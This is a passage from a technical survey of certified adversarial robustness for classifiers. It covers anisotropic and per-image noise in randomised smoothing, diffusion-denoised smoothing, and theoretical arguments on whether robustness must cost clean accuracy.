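The earlier example with a broad and a fine feature gives an idea of what to expect. The table adds results for training with noise on only one feature, and for an attacker who can change only the broad feature. Both attackers have a budget of 0.25.

| Training noise of 0.5 on | Clean accuracy | Attack on the broad feature only | Attack on both features |
|---|---|---|---|
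| Neither feature | 98.7% | 98.3% | 49.9% |
| Both features | 88.2% | 82.6% | 80.0% |
| Broad feature | 98.7% | 98.4% | 46.2% |
| Fine feature | 87.5% | 81.6% | 79.8% |

Adding noise only to the broad feature barely lowers test accuracy, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who can also change the fine feature. Adding noise only to the fine feature protects about as well as uniform noise and lowers accuracy about as much. Selective noise therefore avoids the accuracy loss here only if the attacker can't change the feature that has no added noise.

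The same choice exists in a deep network. For weak noise with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the expansion that turned isotropic noise into a curvature penalty becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\,L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma\,\nabla_x^2 L\big).$$

Isotropic noise penalises curvature equally in every direction, while noise with any other covariance $\Sigma$ penalises it more in some directions than in others. Virtual adversarial training is an extreme case that uses a single direction for each image.

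### Certificates for anisotropic noise

Anisotropic randomised smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies, as ordinary randomised smoothing does, but with different amounts of noise in different directions. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, give a general certificate for it. If an invertible matrix $A$ turns standard Gaussian noise into the chosen noise, we can undo the stretching with $A^{-1}$ and apply the usual certificate. With two classes, the vote cannot change under an attack $\delta$ if

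$$\lVert A^{-1}\delta\rVert_2 < \Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $p_A$ is again the winning class's share of the votes.

Suppose one pixel gets noise of 0.25, another gets noise of 1, and 99% of the copies get the winning label. The guarantee extends 0.58 in the direction of the first pixel and 2.33 in the direction of the second. An attacker limited only by Euclidean distance can put the whole change into the first pixel, so the certified radius is only 0.58. In general, the direction with the least noise determines the radius. Hong and colleagues restrict their method to independent noise for each pixel, because a full matrix for an ImageNet photograph would have about 23 billion entries.

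Adding extra noise to some pixels can't improve on the best Euclidean radius possible with uniform noise, since a network could add the extra noise itself. If the network receives uniform noise of 0.25, it can add more to chosen pixels before classifying the image. Its votes, and therefore its certified radius, are then the same as with anisotropic noise. The same is true of any fixed shift in the noise's average. A fixed noise shape can still stretch the certified region and perhaps make training easier.

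Hong and Hong (2022), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing*, nevertheless reported large gains in both clean accuracy and radius. They trained a small convolutional network to set the mean and standard deviation of each pixel's noise based on the image. The smallest standard deviation determines the radius, so the training objective kept it close to a target value. The table compares this method with uniform noise on ImageNet, with the uniform noise level and the target both set to 1.

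| Certified radius | Uniform noise | Noise chosen for each pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 44% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 54% |
| 1 | 33% | 49% |
| 2 | 19% | 39% |
| 3 | 12% | 30% |

The generator added only about a third of a second to a 27-second certification. But the certificates are doubtful, because the proof assumes that the noise stays the same when an attacker alters the image, whereas altering the image also changes the generator's output. The generator also receives the image before noise has hidden its details, and it can use them to shift the noisy copies towards the correct class, which Hong and Hong describe as one purpose of the noise's mean. The 13-point gain in clean accuracy is therefore weak evidence that anisotropic noise itself reduces the accuracy lost in obtaining a guarantee.

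### Noise shaped like the effect of an attack

In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) chose directions by measuring how attacks change a network's internal activity. They used a small convolutional network and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing.

1. They trained the network normally, then recorded the outputs of its second convolutional layer for clean images and for attacked versions of the same images.
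2. They computed the covariance matrix of the differences. It has large values in the directions in which the attacks move the layer's outputs most.
3. They added Gaussian noise with this covariance to that layer and retrained only the later layers, on clean images.

For comparison, they also tested noise with a separate level for each unit, set from the differences but uncorrelated between units, and equal noise on every unit. All three versions had the same average variance per unit. The table gives accuracy at an attack strength of 0.16. AutoPGD is projected gradient descent with automatic step sizes.

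| Attack | No noise | Equal noise | Separate level for each unit | Full covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 16% | 35% | 39% | 50% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0% | 9% | 13% | 35% |
| AutoPGD | 0% | 4% | 8% | 33% |
| Square Attack | 6% | 59% | 71% | 75% |

The shape of the noise matters, since the same average amount gives 33% robust accuracy under AutoPGD with the full covariance and 4% when spread equally. Most of that gain depends on correlations between units, so knowing which units are vulnerable isn't enough. The noise still lowered clean accuracy, and stronger noise lowered it more. Preble and colleagues suggest this is because their covariance still put too much variance across the decision boundary, which makes the classes harder to tell apart.

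The directions can be chosen without attacked images, by measuring the covariance from images with ordinary Gaussian noise. At an AutoPGD strength of 0.04, this gave 69% accuracy, compared with 72% for the covariance measured from attacks, and at a strength of 0.18 it did better, with 33% against 25%. The early layers seem to amplify some directions whatever causes the change, so isotropic noise at the input has a useful shape by the time it reaches the second layer. That may also be why plain input noise with $\sigma = 0.45$ did about as well as some of the shaped noise against weak and moderate attacks.

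Adversarial training was still better. At a strength of 0.1 it gave 74% accuracy under projected gradient descent, compared with 57% for the shaped noise.

### Jacobian penalties aimed at chosen directions

In *Shortcut Invariance*, Pal, Varshney and Rai (November 2025) choose directions by their correlation with the label. They aim to stop classifiers from relying on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. They train the classifier together with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from it. The autoencoder's training encourages each number to describe a separate property, such as colour or shape. For each batch of images, they measure the correlation $v_i$ between each number and the label, and add noise with standard deviation $\alpha v_i$ to that number before it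 reaches the classifier.

Their objective also penalises any difference between the classifier's scores with and without the noise. For weak noise, this second part is approximately

$$\alpha^2\sum_i v_i^2\,\lVert J_i\rVert^2,$$

where $J_i$ is the column of the Jacobian that gives the response of all the scores to the $i$-th number. Like the usual Frobenius penalty, it adds up squared responses, but it weights each one by the squared correlation with the label. The noise in the main loss adds similar terms for slope and curvature.

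Pal and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits, where the task was to tell digits below 5 from the rest. They deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a classifier that uses only shape can reach about 75% accuracy. The table shows how accuracy depends on how often colour matched the label in training. In the reversed test, colour usually matched the wrong label.

| Colour matches label in training | Ordinary, similar test images | Ordinary, reversed colours | Aimed penalty, similar test images | Aimed penalty, reversed colours |
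|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74.4% | 73.8% | 68.8% | 69.9% |
| 90% | 83.2% | 27.3% | 72.1% | 71.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 70.8% | 70.3% |

The penalty works well when there is a shortcut to remove. When colour is uninformative (first row), it lowers accuracy on similar test images by 5.6 points, because the features most strongly correlated with the label are then the ones the classifier should use. The method separates shortcuts from useful features only by assuming that shortcuts correlate more strongly with the label.

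In a control experiment, uniform noise failed to improve accuracy on reversed colours. This could be partly because the control set every $v_i$ to 1, which added more noise to every number, including the one for colour, whose correlation was about 0.72. The aimed penalty also failed when the autoencoder mixed colour with other properties, and accuracy on reversed colours fell to about 10%. None of these experiments included an adversarial attack, and an attacker could still exploit the less correlated directions, which the penalty hardly affects.

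### Features that an attacker cannot change

Leaving some directions unprotected is harmless if an attacker can't use them, which is rarely true of pixels but can be true of network traffic. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) studied language models that classify connections as normal or as various kinds of attack, based on a text description of their measured features. A remote attacker can directly choose some features, such as the size of the packets they send, but not others, such as how many bytes the server returns. Li added noise only to the features the attacker directly controls, both in training and in the vote. The certificate then covers only changes to those features, up to the radius.

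On HIKARI-2021, a three-class data set of encrypted traffic, restricted noise seemed to eliminate the loss of accuracy completely. The table shows how often one model, Qwen3-8B, predicted correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.05.

| Noise level | Noise on controllable features | Noise on all features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 81% |
| 1 | 100% | 33% |

At the highest noise level, uniform noise reduced certified accuracy to chance. But the model had trained only with restricted noise, so the right-hand column also includes the effect of testing with noise on features that were never noisy in training. Li checked this by training other models with uniform noise. The next table compares certified accuracy at $\sigma = 0.25$ for both language models and all three data sets.

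| Data and model | Restricted noise | Uniform noise, model trained on restricted noise | Uniform noise in training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI, Qwen3-8B | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| HIKARI, LLaMA3-8B | 82% | 33% | 99% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3-8B | 68% | 22% | 64% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3-8B | 76% | 4% | 57% |
| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3-8B | 10% | 9% | 60% |
| RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3-8B | 4% | 5% | 67% |

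With matching noise in training and testing, restricted noise was better by 4 and 19 points on CIC-IDS-2018, but uniform noise was much better on three of the other four rows. Restricted noise did so badly on RT-IoT2022 because two noisy copies of each training example were too few to make the models stable. With four copies, restricted noise reached 69% and 76%, compared with 52% and 58% for uniform noise.

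Li also tested the models trained with uniform noise by adding noise to randomly chosen features, equal in number to the controllable ones. Averaged over the six combinations, certified accuracy was 72% with random features and 70% with the controllable ones. Adding noise to fewer features seems to explain the gain as well as choosing the controllable ones does. The choice still matters for security, because a certificate for randomly chosen features gives little information about what an attacker can do.

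On CIC-IDS-2018, restricted noise lowered ordinary accuracy only modestly. The LLaMA3 model classified about 84% of connections correctly before noise training, and the vote classified 82% correctly at $\sigma = 0.25$ and 78% at $\sigma = 1$. The main weakness is that the list of protected features leaves out those an attacker can influence indirectly, such as average delays over a whole connection, so a patient attacker could move outside the certified directions.

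### A noise level for each image

Using a single noise level for all images is a compromise, because some images can tolerate much more noise than others. Strong noise gives a larger certified radius to an image far from any decision boundary, but an image close to a boundary may be classified correctly only if the noise is weak.

However, choosing the noise level for each image can invalidate the certificate. Suppose 99% of an image's noisy copies get the right label at $\sigma = 1$, which would normally certify a radius of 2.33. Now suppose an attacker moves the image by only 0.1, and the rule for choosing the noise level switches to $\sigma = 0.01$. On CIFAR-10, the new copies all lie within about 0.6 of the altered image, while the original copies were about 55 away. The network could therefore mislabel every new copy even though it labeled 99% of the original ones correctly.

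Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the certificate remains valid if the noise level is constant throughout the certified region. It can vary freely outside that region. To guarantee this, they use randomised smoothing twice:

1. A first network, the estimator, classifies noisy copies of the image by which noise level would suit it best. The vote among these copies selects a level, and the usual certificate gives a radius $R_\sigma$ within which the selection cannot change.
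2. A second network classifies new copies with the selected noise level, which gives a prediction and a second radius $R_c$.
3. The certified radius is the smaller of $R_\sigma$ and $R_c$. The chance that the certificate is wrong is at most the sum of the chances for the two votes.

Sun and colleagues computed the certified radius of each training image at each candidate noise level, then trained the estimator to select levels with larger radii. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with candidate levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The last column shows results after they also retrained the classifier on images with the selected amounts of noise.

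| Certified radius | Fixed $\sigma = 0.25$ | Fixed $\sigma = 0.5$ | Fixed $\sigma = 1$ | Selected level | Selected level, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.6% | 73.5% | 48.0% | 68.3% | 70.5% |
| 0.5 | 57.0% | 49.5% | 32.2% | 41.3% | 45.3% |
| 0.75 | 35.3% | 38.2% | 25.2% | 29.0% | 34.2% |
| 1.25 | 0% | 19.5% | 14.5% | 12.7% | 17.8% |
| 1.75 | 0% | 0% | 7.3% | 4.7% | 8.8% |
| 2.5 | 0% | 0% | 2.2% | 1.8% | 3.1% |

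Compared with strong fixed noise, selecting the noise level adds more than 20 points of clean accuracy and still certifies some images at large radii. This improves the trade-off but doesn't remove it. A fixed level of 0.5 did better than either selected version at every radius up to 1.25 in the table. At large radii, the version without retraining was slightly worse than fixed $\sigma = 1$. The retrained version was slightly better than the fixed-noise classifiers there, but those classifiers had no such retraining.

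The estimator probably limits the gain. Its own noise must be at least as strong as the strongest candidate, here $\sigma = 1$, to avoid restricting the final radius. It therefore has to use very noisy copies to estimate which images need weak noise.

*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) describes an earlier method that combines several fixed noise levels and, according to Sun and colleagues, always uses the largest one that can certify the image. On CIFAR-10, it had higher clean accuracy than the retrained dual method, at 76.5%, but its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was lower, 39.2% compared with 45.3%. On ImageNet, the two had almost the same clean accuracy, and the dual method had higher certified accuracy at radii from 0.5 to 1.5 but lower at 2. Certification took 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with the dual method and 14.1 seconds with a fixed noise level.

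### Removing the noise before classification

Denoised smoothing keeps isotropic noise but adds a denoiser, a second network meant to remove the noise from each copy separately before classification. The vote still combines only labels. The certificate remains valid because its proof allows any procedure for labelling a noisy copy, including one that denoises it first.

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced the method as a way to certify existing classifiers without retraining them. The denoisers of the time were not good enough to beat noise training. On ImageNet, the vote had 60% clean accuracy and 33% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, compared with 67% and 49% for Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained networks.

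Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser instead. Diffusion models are trained to recover images from mixtures of the form

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\alpha_t$ falls as the step number $t$ rises. Dividing by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ gives the image plus noise of standard deviation $\sqrt{(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t}$. To clean a copy with noise level $\sigma$, one finds the step at which this expression equals $\sigma$, multiplies the copy by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ and runs the model once.

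An image generator normally repeats this for many steps, adding a little new noise each time. Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers were more accurate after a single step. They argue that the first step already has all the available information about the image, and that further steps only destroy some of it or invent detail.

The ImageNet classifier they used had 88.6% accuracy without any defence, compared with about 74% for the ResNet-50 in the earlier experiments. To separate the effect of denoising from that of the better classifier, the table also shows how far each vote's accuracy falls below that of the same kind of network without noise.

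| Noise level | Noise-trained vote | Points lost | Denoised vote | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67.0% | 7 | 82.8% | 6 |
| 0.5 | 57.0% | 17 | 77.1% | 12 |
| 1 | 44.0% | 30 | 60.0% | 29 |

The denoised votes are about 16 to 20 points more accurate, but most of that difference existed before noise was added. The drop in accuracy caused by noise is clearly smaller only at $\sigma = 0.5$. Certified accuracy rose from 49% to 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 and from 37% to 54.3% at a radius of 1. At a radius of 3 it was 13.1%, while the best noise-trained method of the time reached 23.4%.

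On CIFAR-10, the loss of clean accuracy shrank much more. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the noise-trained vote had 75% clean accuracy, about 20 points less than an ordinary network. The denoised vote had 88.1%, or 91.2% after Carlini and colleagues retrained the classifier on denoised images. The same classifier had 97.9% without any defence, so the loss was 7 to 10 points. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 43% to 63.0%, and to 65.5% with retraining.

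The classifier matters more than the denoiser in this comparison too. The classifier used was a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of photographs. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues repeated the comparison on 500 test images with a ResNet-110, the kind of network that Cohen and colleagues had trained with noise. With that network, denoising alone raised clean accuracy only from 75% to 78.4%. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) also points out that the classifier after the denoiser limits how well the method can perform.

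### Why denoised images still cause errors

Even a good denoiser does not return the original image. If the model's estimate of the noise is $\hat\epsilon$, the cleaned image is

$$\hat{x} = x + \sigma(\epsilon - \hat\epsilon),$$

so any error in the estimate remains in the image, multiplied by the noise level. Hedayatnia and colleagues measured the difference on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that it grew steadily with $\sigma$. They call this covariate shift, a general term for test inputs that differ systematically from the training inputs.

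Carlini and colleagues had already found that retraining the classifier on denoised images reduces the problem. For each image, Hedayatnia and colleagues drew random noise, changed it in the direction that most increased the classifier's loss after denoising, and trained the classifier on the result. This is a form of adversarial training in which the attacker controls the noise. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for the ResNet-110, with the clean accuracy of the same vote in brackets.

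| Method | Certified at radius 0.5 | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise training, no denoiser | 43.0% (75.0%) | 22.0% (66.0%) |
| Denoiser, ordinary classifier | 45.2% (78.4%) | 23.0% (62.0%) |
| Denoiser, classifier retrained on random noise | 57.0% (79.0%) | 42.8% (72.8%) |
| Denoiser, classifier retrained on worst-case noise | 62.8% (75.2%) | 46.6% (75.2%) |

Most of the improvement at a radius of 1 came from retraining on ordinary denoised images, which almost doubled certified accuracy and raised clean accuracy by 11 points. Worst-case noise added another 4 points of certified accuracy. At a radius of 0.5, it added 6 points of certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by 4 points. On ImageNet, clean accuracy at $\sigma = 0.5$ rose from 73% without retraining to 76% with random noise and 79% with worst-case noise. Those figures come from only 100 test images, so differences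 of a few points could be chance.

### What the recovered accuracy says about the loss

A denoiser cannot restore information that the noise has removed from an image, so it can only combine what is left with what it has learned about images in general. In principle, a single network trained on noisy images could learn to do the same and reach the same accuracy. The denoised vote labels 91% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at $\sigma = 0.25$, so the noisy copies must still contain enough information to recognise nearly all of those images. Noise training lost 20 points at this level, mostly because the network failed to learn how to use that information.

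A shortage of training data is a likely reason. The noise-trained CIFAR-10 networks labelled almost all their noisy training images correctly but did badly on new ones. The methods that recovered the most accuracy also used knowledge from much larger image collections. On ImageNet, where noise-trained networks already had over a million examples, denoising reduced the accuracy loss much less.

The cause of the loss under stronger noise is less clear. At $\sigma = 1$, the denoised ImageNet vote was still 29 points below its classifier's normal accuracy. With a smaller classifier, Hedayatnia and colleagues raised clean accuracy at this noise level from 59% to 67% by retraining on random noise, and to 68% with worst-case noise. Part of the loss therefore arose because the classifier hadn't been trained on denoised images. The rest could come from information the noise destroyed, or from errors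 that better denoisers and classifiers would correct.

These gains also require a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet system has 857 million parameters, most of them in the denoiser, and every noisy copy of an image has to pass through both the denoiser and the classifier. Even with CIFAR-10's small images, one processor handled 825 copies per second, so certifying one image with the usual 100,000 copies takes about two minutes.

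## Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, every known way of making a classifier strongly robust lowers its clean accuracy. One explanation is that the two goals conflict, so no classifier could be best at both. Another is that such a classifier exists but current methods can't find it with the data and networks available. Most research on this question is about adversarial training, and only some of the conclusions carry over to noise or gradient penalties.

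### A task in which the goals conflict

The best-known argument for a real conflict comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They constructed a task with two equally common labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label with probability $p$ and its opposite otherwise, and $d$ weak features:

$$x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1).$$

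With $p = 0.95$, $d = 3{,}072$ and $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d}$ (about 0.054), the strong feature alone gives an accuracy of 95%, and a single weak feature gives only 52%. But the average of all the weak features has mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, so its sign matches the label with probability $\Phi(3)$, or 99.9%.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by $2\eta$, about 0.11. Moving each weak feature that far towards the wrong label changes its mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The weak features then look as they would for the opposite label, and the sign of their average is right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a change of 0.11 can't flip its sign.

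No combination of the features avoids the problem. Let $e_a$ be a classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature agrees with the label, and let $e_d$ be its error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature disagrees with the label.

1. The clean error rate is $p\,e_a + (1-p)\,e_d$.
2. After the attack, an input whose strong feature is right looks just like a clean input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier gets the attacked input right only when it would get that clean input wrong, which happens with probability $e_d$. By the same reasoning, it gets an attacked input with a wrong strong feature right with probability $e_a$.
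3. Accuracy under this attack is therefore $p\,e_d + (1-p)\,e_a$. Since $p$ is at least one half, this is at most $p/(1-p)$ times the clean error rate.

With $p = 0.95$, that factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean and 95% robust accuracy. To do better than 95% on clean inputs, a classifier has to trust the weak features when they contradict the strong one, and the attacker can make them do so in 95% of inputs. More training data would not help, because the bound holds for every possible classifier.

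The conflict depends on the attacker's norm, so it affects the two smoothing methods differently. In Euclidean distance, the class means are 6 apart across all the weak features together, while the two values of the strong feature are 2 apart. Isotropic noise therefore hides the strong feature first, and a classifier trained with noise would rely mainly on the weak features at every noise level. A strong L1 gradient penalty instead favours the strong feature, because separating the class scores by a given amount through the weak features takes a gradient with an L1 norm about 18 times larger. The model can help explain why gradient penalties and adversarial training under the maximum norm lower accuracy. For isotropic noise, the earlier example with one broad and one fine feature is a better guide.

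On real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell as they trained against larger attacks. Their CIFAR-10 network had 92.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training, but 89.6% when trained against attacks of size 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255. Using clean images for half of each batch at 8/255 raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%.

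They also varied the number of training images. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few images, especially on MNIST, but lowered it with the full training sets. This is consistent with a real conflict between robustness and accuracy, because an ordinary network needs enough data before it can make good use of weak features. We can't tell from this result what would happen with far more images than these data sets contain.

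### Fragile features in real images

The argument applies to photographs only if they contain features that predict the label but that a small change can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that they do. Their main experiment trained networks on images that seem to have the wrong labels:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
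2. Change the image slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat. To a person it still looks like a dog.
3. Put the altered image in a new training set with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on this set in the ordinary way, and test it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

The table gives the resulting test accuracy. In the second row, the new label was random. In the third, every image of a class got the same wrong label. For example, all dogs might be labeled as cats.

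| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, one fixed wrong label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The third row is the most convincing. Everything a person can see in those training images points to the wrong answer, so a network that learned only visible features would do worse than chance on the test set. The network must have learned from the small changes, and what it learned also applied to normal photographs.

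In a reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered unrelated images until an adversarially trained network's last internal layer responded to them much as it did to the original training images. The altered images kept mainly the features that the robust network used. Ordinary training on these images, without any attacks, then produced a network with considerable robustness.

These results explain why ordinary networks are fragile and show that a robust network gives up useful information, but it is less clear how much accuracy it must lose. If a fragile texture and the shape of the ears both identify the same cat, a network can ignore the texture and still classify the cat correctly. Ilyas and colleagues point out that in tasks very similar to their theoretical one, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, although ordinary training finds a fragile one.

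Some adversarial examples don't use predictive features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of network weights. Fixing such a blind spot removes no information about the label, so in principle it need not lower clean accuracy.

### Limits on randomised smoothing

In 2020, several groups proved that randomised smoothing has limits when inputs have many dimensions. Their results cover attacks measured in a $p$-norm, $\lVert\delta\rVert_p = (\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$. The Euclidean norm is the case $p = 2$, and the maximum norm is the limit as $p \to \infty$.

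An attacker with a maximum-norm budget of $\varepsilon$ can move an image a Euclidean distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. The usual certificate has to hold for every possible network, so a shift of that size must barely change the distribution of noisy copies. Otherwise some network could tell the shifted copies from the unshifted ones and label them differently. With Gaussian noise, $\sigma$ therefore has to grow in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. If 99% of the copies get the winning label, certifying the usual budgets requires $\sigma$ of about 0.75 on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on ImageNet. Even at $\sigma = 1$, the noise-trained ImageNet vote had only 44% clean accuracy.

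Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that no other kind of noise avoids this growth. For every norm with $p > 2$, the average squared noise in 99% of the pixels must grow at least in proportion to $d^{1-2/p}$, which becomes $d$ under the maximum norm. When $p$ is 2 or less, a constant amount of noise per pixel is enough.

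Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, fixed the noise level instead and asked how large the certified radius could be. They considered symmetric noise with a continuous distribution, drawn independently for each pixel. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the vote shares of the two leading classes and $p_1$ is at least one half, the radius is at most

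$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2}\,d^{\frac12-\frac1p}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_2}}\right).$$

The proof uses a network that adds up all the input values. The sum of many independent noise values is roughly Gaussian whatever their distribution, so other noise has much the same limit as Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.25$ and vote shares of 99% and 1%, Gaussian noise certifies predictions against changes of up to 2.7/255 to every pixel. By this formula, no other noise of the kind the proof covers could certify more than 8.1/255.

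*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proves the most general theorem. The noise can depend on the input in any way, and the only requirement is that two inputs at least 1 apart remain distinguishable after the noise. For $d$-dimensional inputs, the certifiable radius is then at most of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ under the maximum norm and at most a constant under the Euclidean norm. Gaussian noise achieves the best possible dependence on $d$.

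Larger images can tolerate more noise, so the theorems don't prove Blum and colleagues' conclusion that the noise required in high dimensions would eventually hide the useful information in an image. Shrinking a photograph from 224 by 224 pixels to 32 by 32 reduces noise of 2.6 to 0.37, which is what a 32-by-32 image needs for the same budget of 4/255. The larger photograph loses its fine detail, but its coarse content is as readable as that of the small image.

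Under the maximum norm, the requirement of Yang, Duan and colleagues is also stricter than it sounds. Two images that differ in only one pixel, black in one and white in the other, are a distance of 1 apart, so the noise must leave them distinguishable, even though classifying photographs doesn't require telling them apart.

The theorems also assume that the certificate uses only the vote shares. Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues argue in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) that this assumption is the source of the limits. The standard certificate assumes the worst network consistent with the vote, but the actual network may be much safer. They proposed testing the network with several other kinds of noise to learn more about the shape of its decision boundary. They use the extra noise only to compute the certificate, so predictions and clean accuracy stay the same.

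In tests on three CIFAR-10 networks, the standard certificate appeared too pessimistic for nearly half of the correctly classified images. But in general, the number of noise distributions needed to approach a perfect certificate grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) instead adds the noise in lower-dimensional spaces, and still certifies robustness to Euclidean changes to the full image.

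These limits apply only to classifiers that decide by vote. A network could be accurate and robust even if randomised smoothing could not prove it.

### A robust classifier for separated classes

The strongest theoretical case that the loss is avoidable comes from Yang and colleagues, whose training experiments showed gradient penalties doing worse than adversarial training. They measured how far apart images with different labels are in the maximum norm. The table leaves out a few duplicated or very noisy images.

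| Data | Closest training images with different labels | Closest test and training images with different labels | Attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

In every data set, the closest pair is more than twice the budget apart, so an attacker can't make two images with different labels meet in the middle. Yang and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever whole classes are separated in this way. Let $2r$ be the smallest distance between any two classes, and give each class $i$ the score

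$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}(x, \text{class } i),$$

where the distance is to the nearest possible image of that class. The classifier chooses the class with the lowest score.

1. An unmodified image has a score of 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other class.
2. Moving the image by a distance of $r$ changes its distance to any class by at most $r$, and therefore changes each score by at most 1.
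3. After any change smaller than $r$, the correct score is still below 1 and every other score is still above 1, so the prediction stays the same.

The scores are locally Lipschitz, meaning they change by at most $1/r$ times the change in the input. For CIFAR-10, $r$ would be 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation budget. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off comes from the training methods and is not inherent in these data sets. They also built neural networks with high accuracy and robustness on some of the data sets, as evidence that networks can represent such functions.

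### What separation leaves open

The classifier in the proof requires every image that could belong to each class. In practice we have only the training images. Measuring distance to those instead gives a nearest-neighbour rule, which assigns each image the label of the closest training image. On raw pixels, this rule labels well under half of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Pixel distance is a poor guide to what a picture shows, so a test image can be far from every training image and still be closest to one from the wrong class.

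A data set with random labels can also be separated. If every image were far from every other image, the theorem would guarantee a robust classifier that reproduces all the random labels, but that classifier would be useless on new images.

Measuring the distances between differently labeled examples in a finite data set can't rule out the conflict that Tsipras and colleagues described. If we drew 50,000 inputs from their task, with 3,072 weak features as before, the closest two with different labels would differ by about 3.8 in the maximum norm, which is about 35 times the attacker's budget. The task would look much better separated than CIFAR-10, although accuracy and robustness provably conflict in it. Random points in thousands of dimensions are almost always far apart, so large distances are weak evidence that accuracy and robustness are compatible.

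Yang and colleagues object that the classes in the task of Tsipras and colleagues are not truly separated, because Gaussian distributions extend forever and therefore overlap. This is correct, but the overlap would not appear in any sample of realistic size. They also object that the theorem needs an attacker who can move each weak feature by the full distance between its class means, while real attack budgets are far smaller than the distances between images. But the class means can be very close in every pixel even when any two images differ greatly in some pixel. And even at half the budget in the theorem, the attacker can make the weak features useless, so a milder conflict remains.

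Yang and colleagues show that overlapping classes are not the obstacle on these benchmarks, so a classifier can be both accurate and robust on the existing images. The difficulty is learning one that also works on new images. They acknowledge that their measurements don't prove that perfect accuracy and robustness are possible on new images.

### Learning from limited data

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, training for robustness on too little data can move a model away from it. Raghunathan and others argued this in 2020 by studying linear regression. Suppose, for example, that the correct answer always equals feature $a$, and feature $b$ is irrelevant but varies three times as much. The training method chooses the smallest weights that fit the data.

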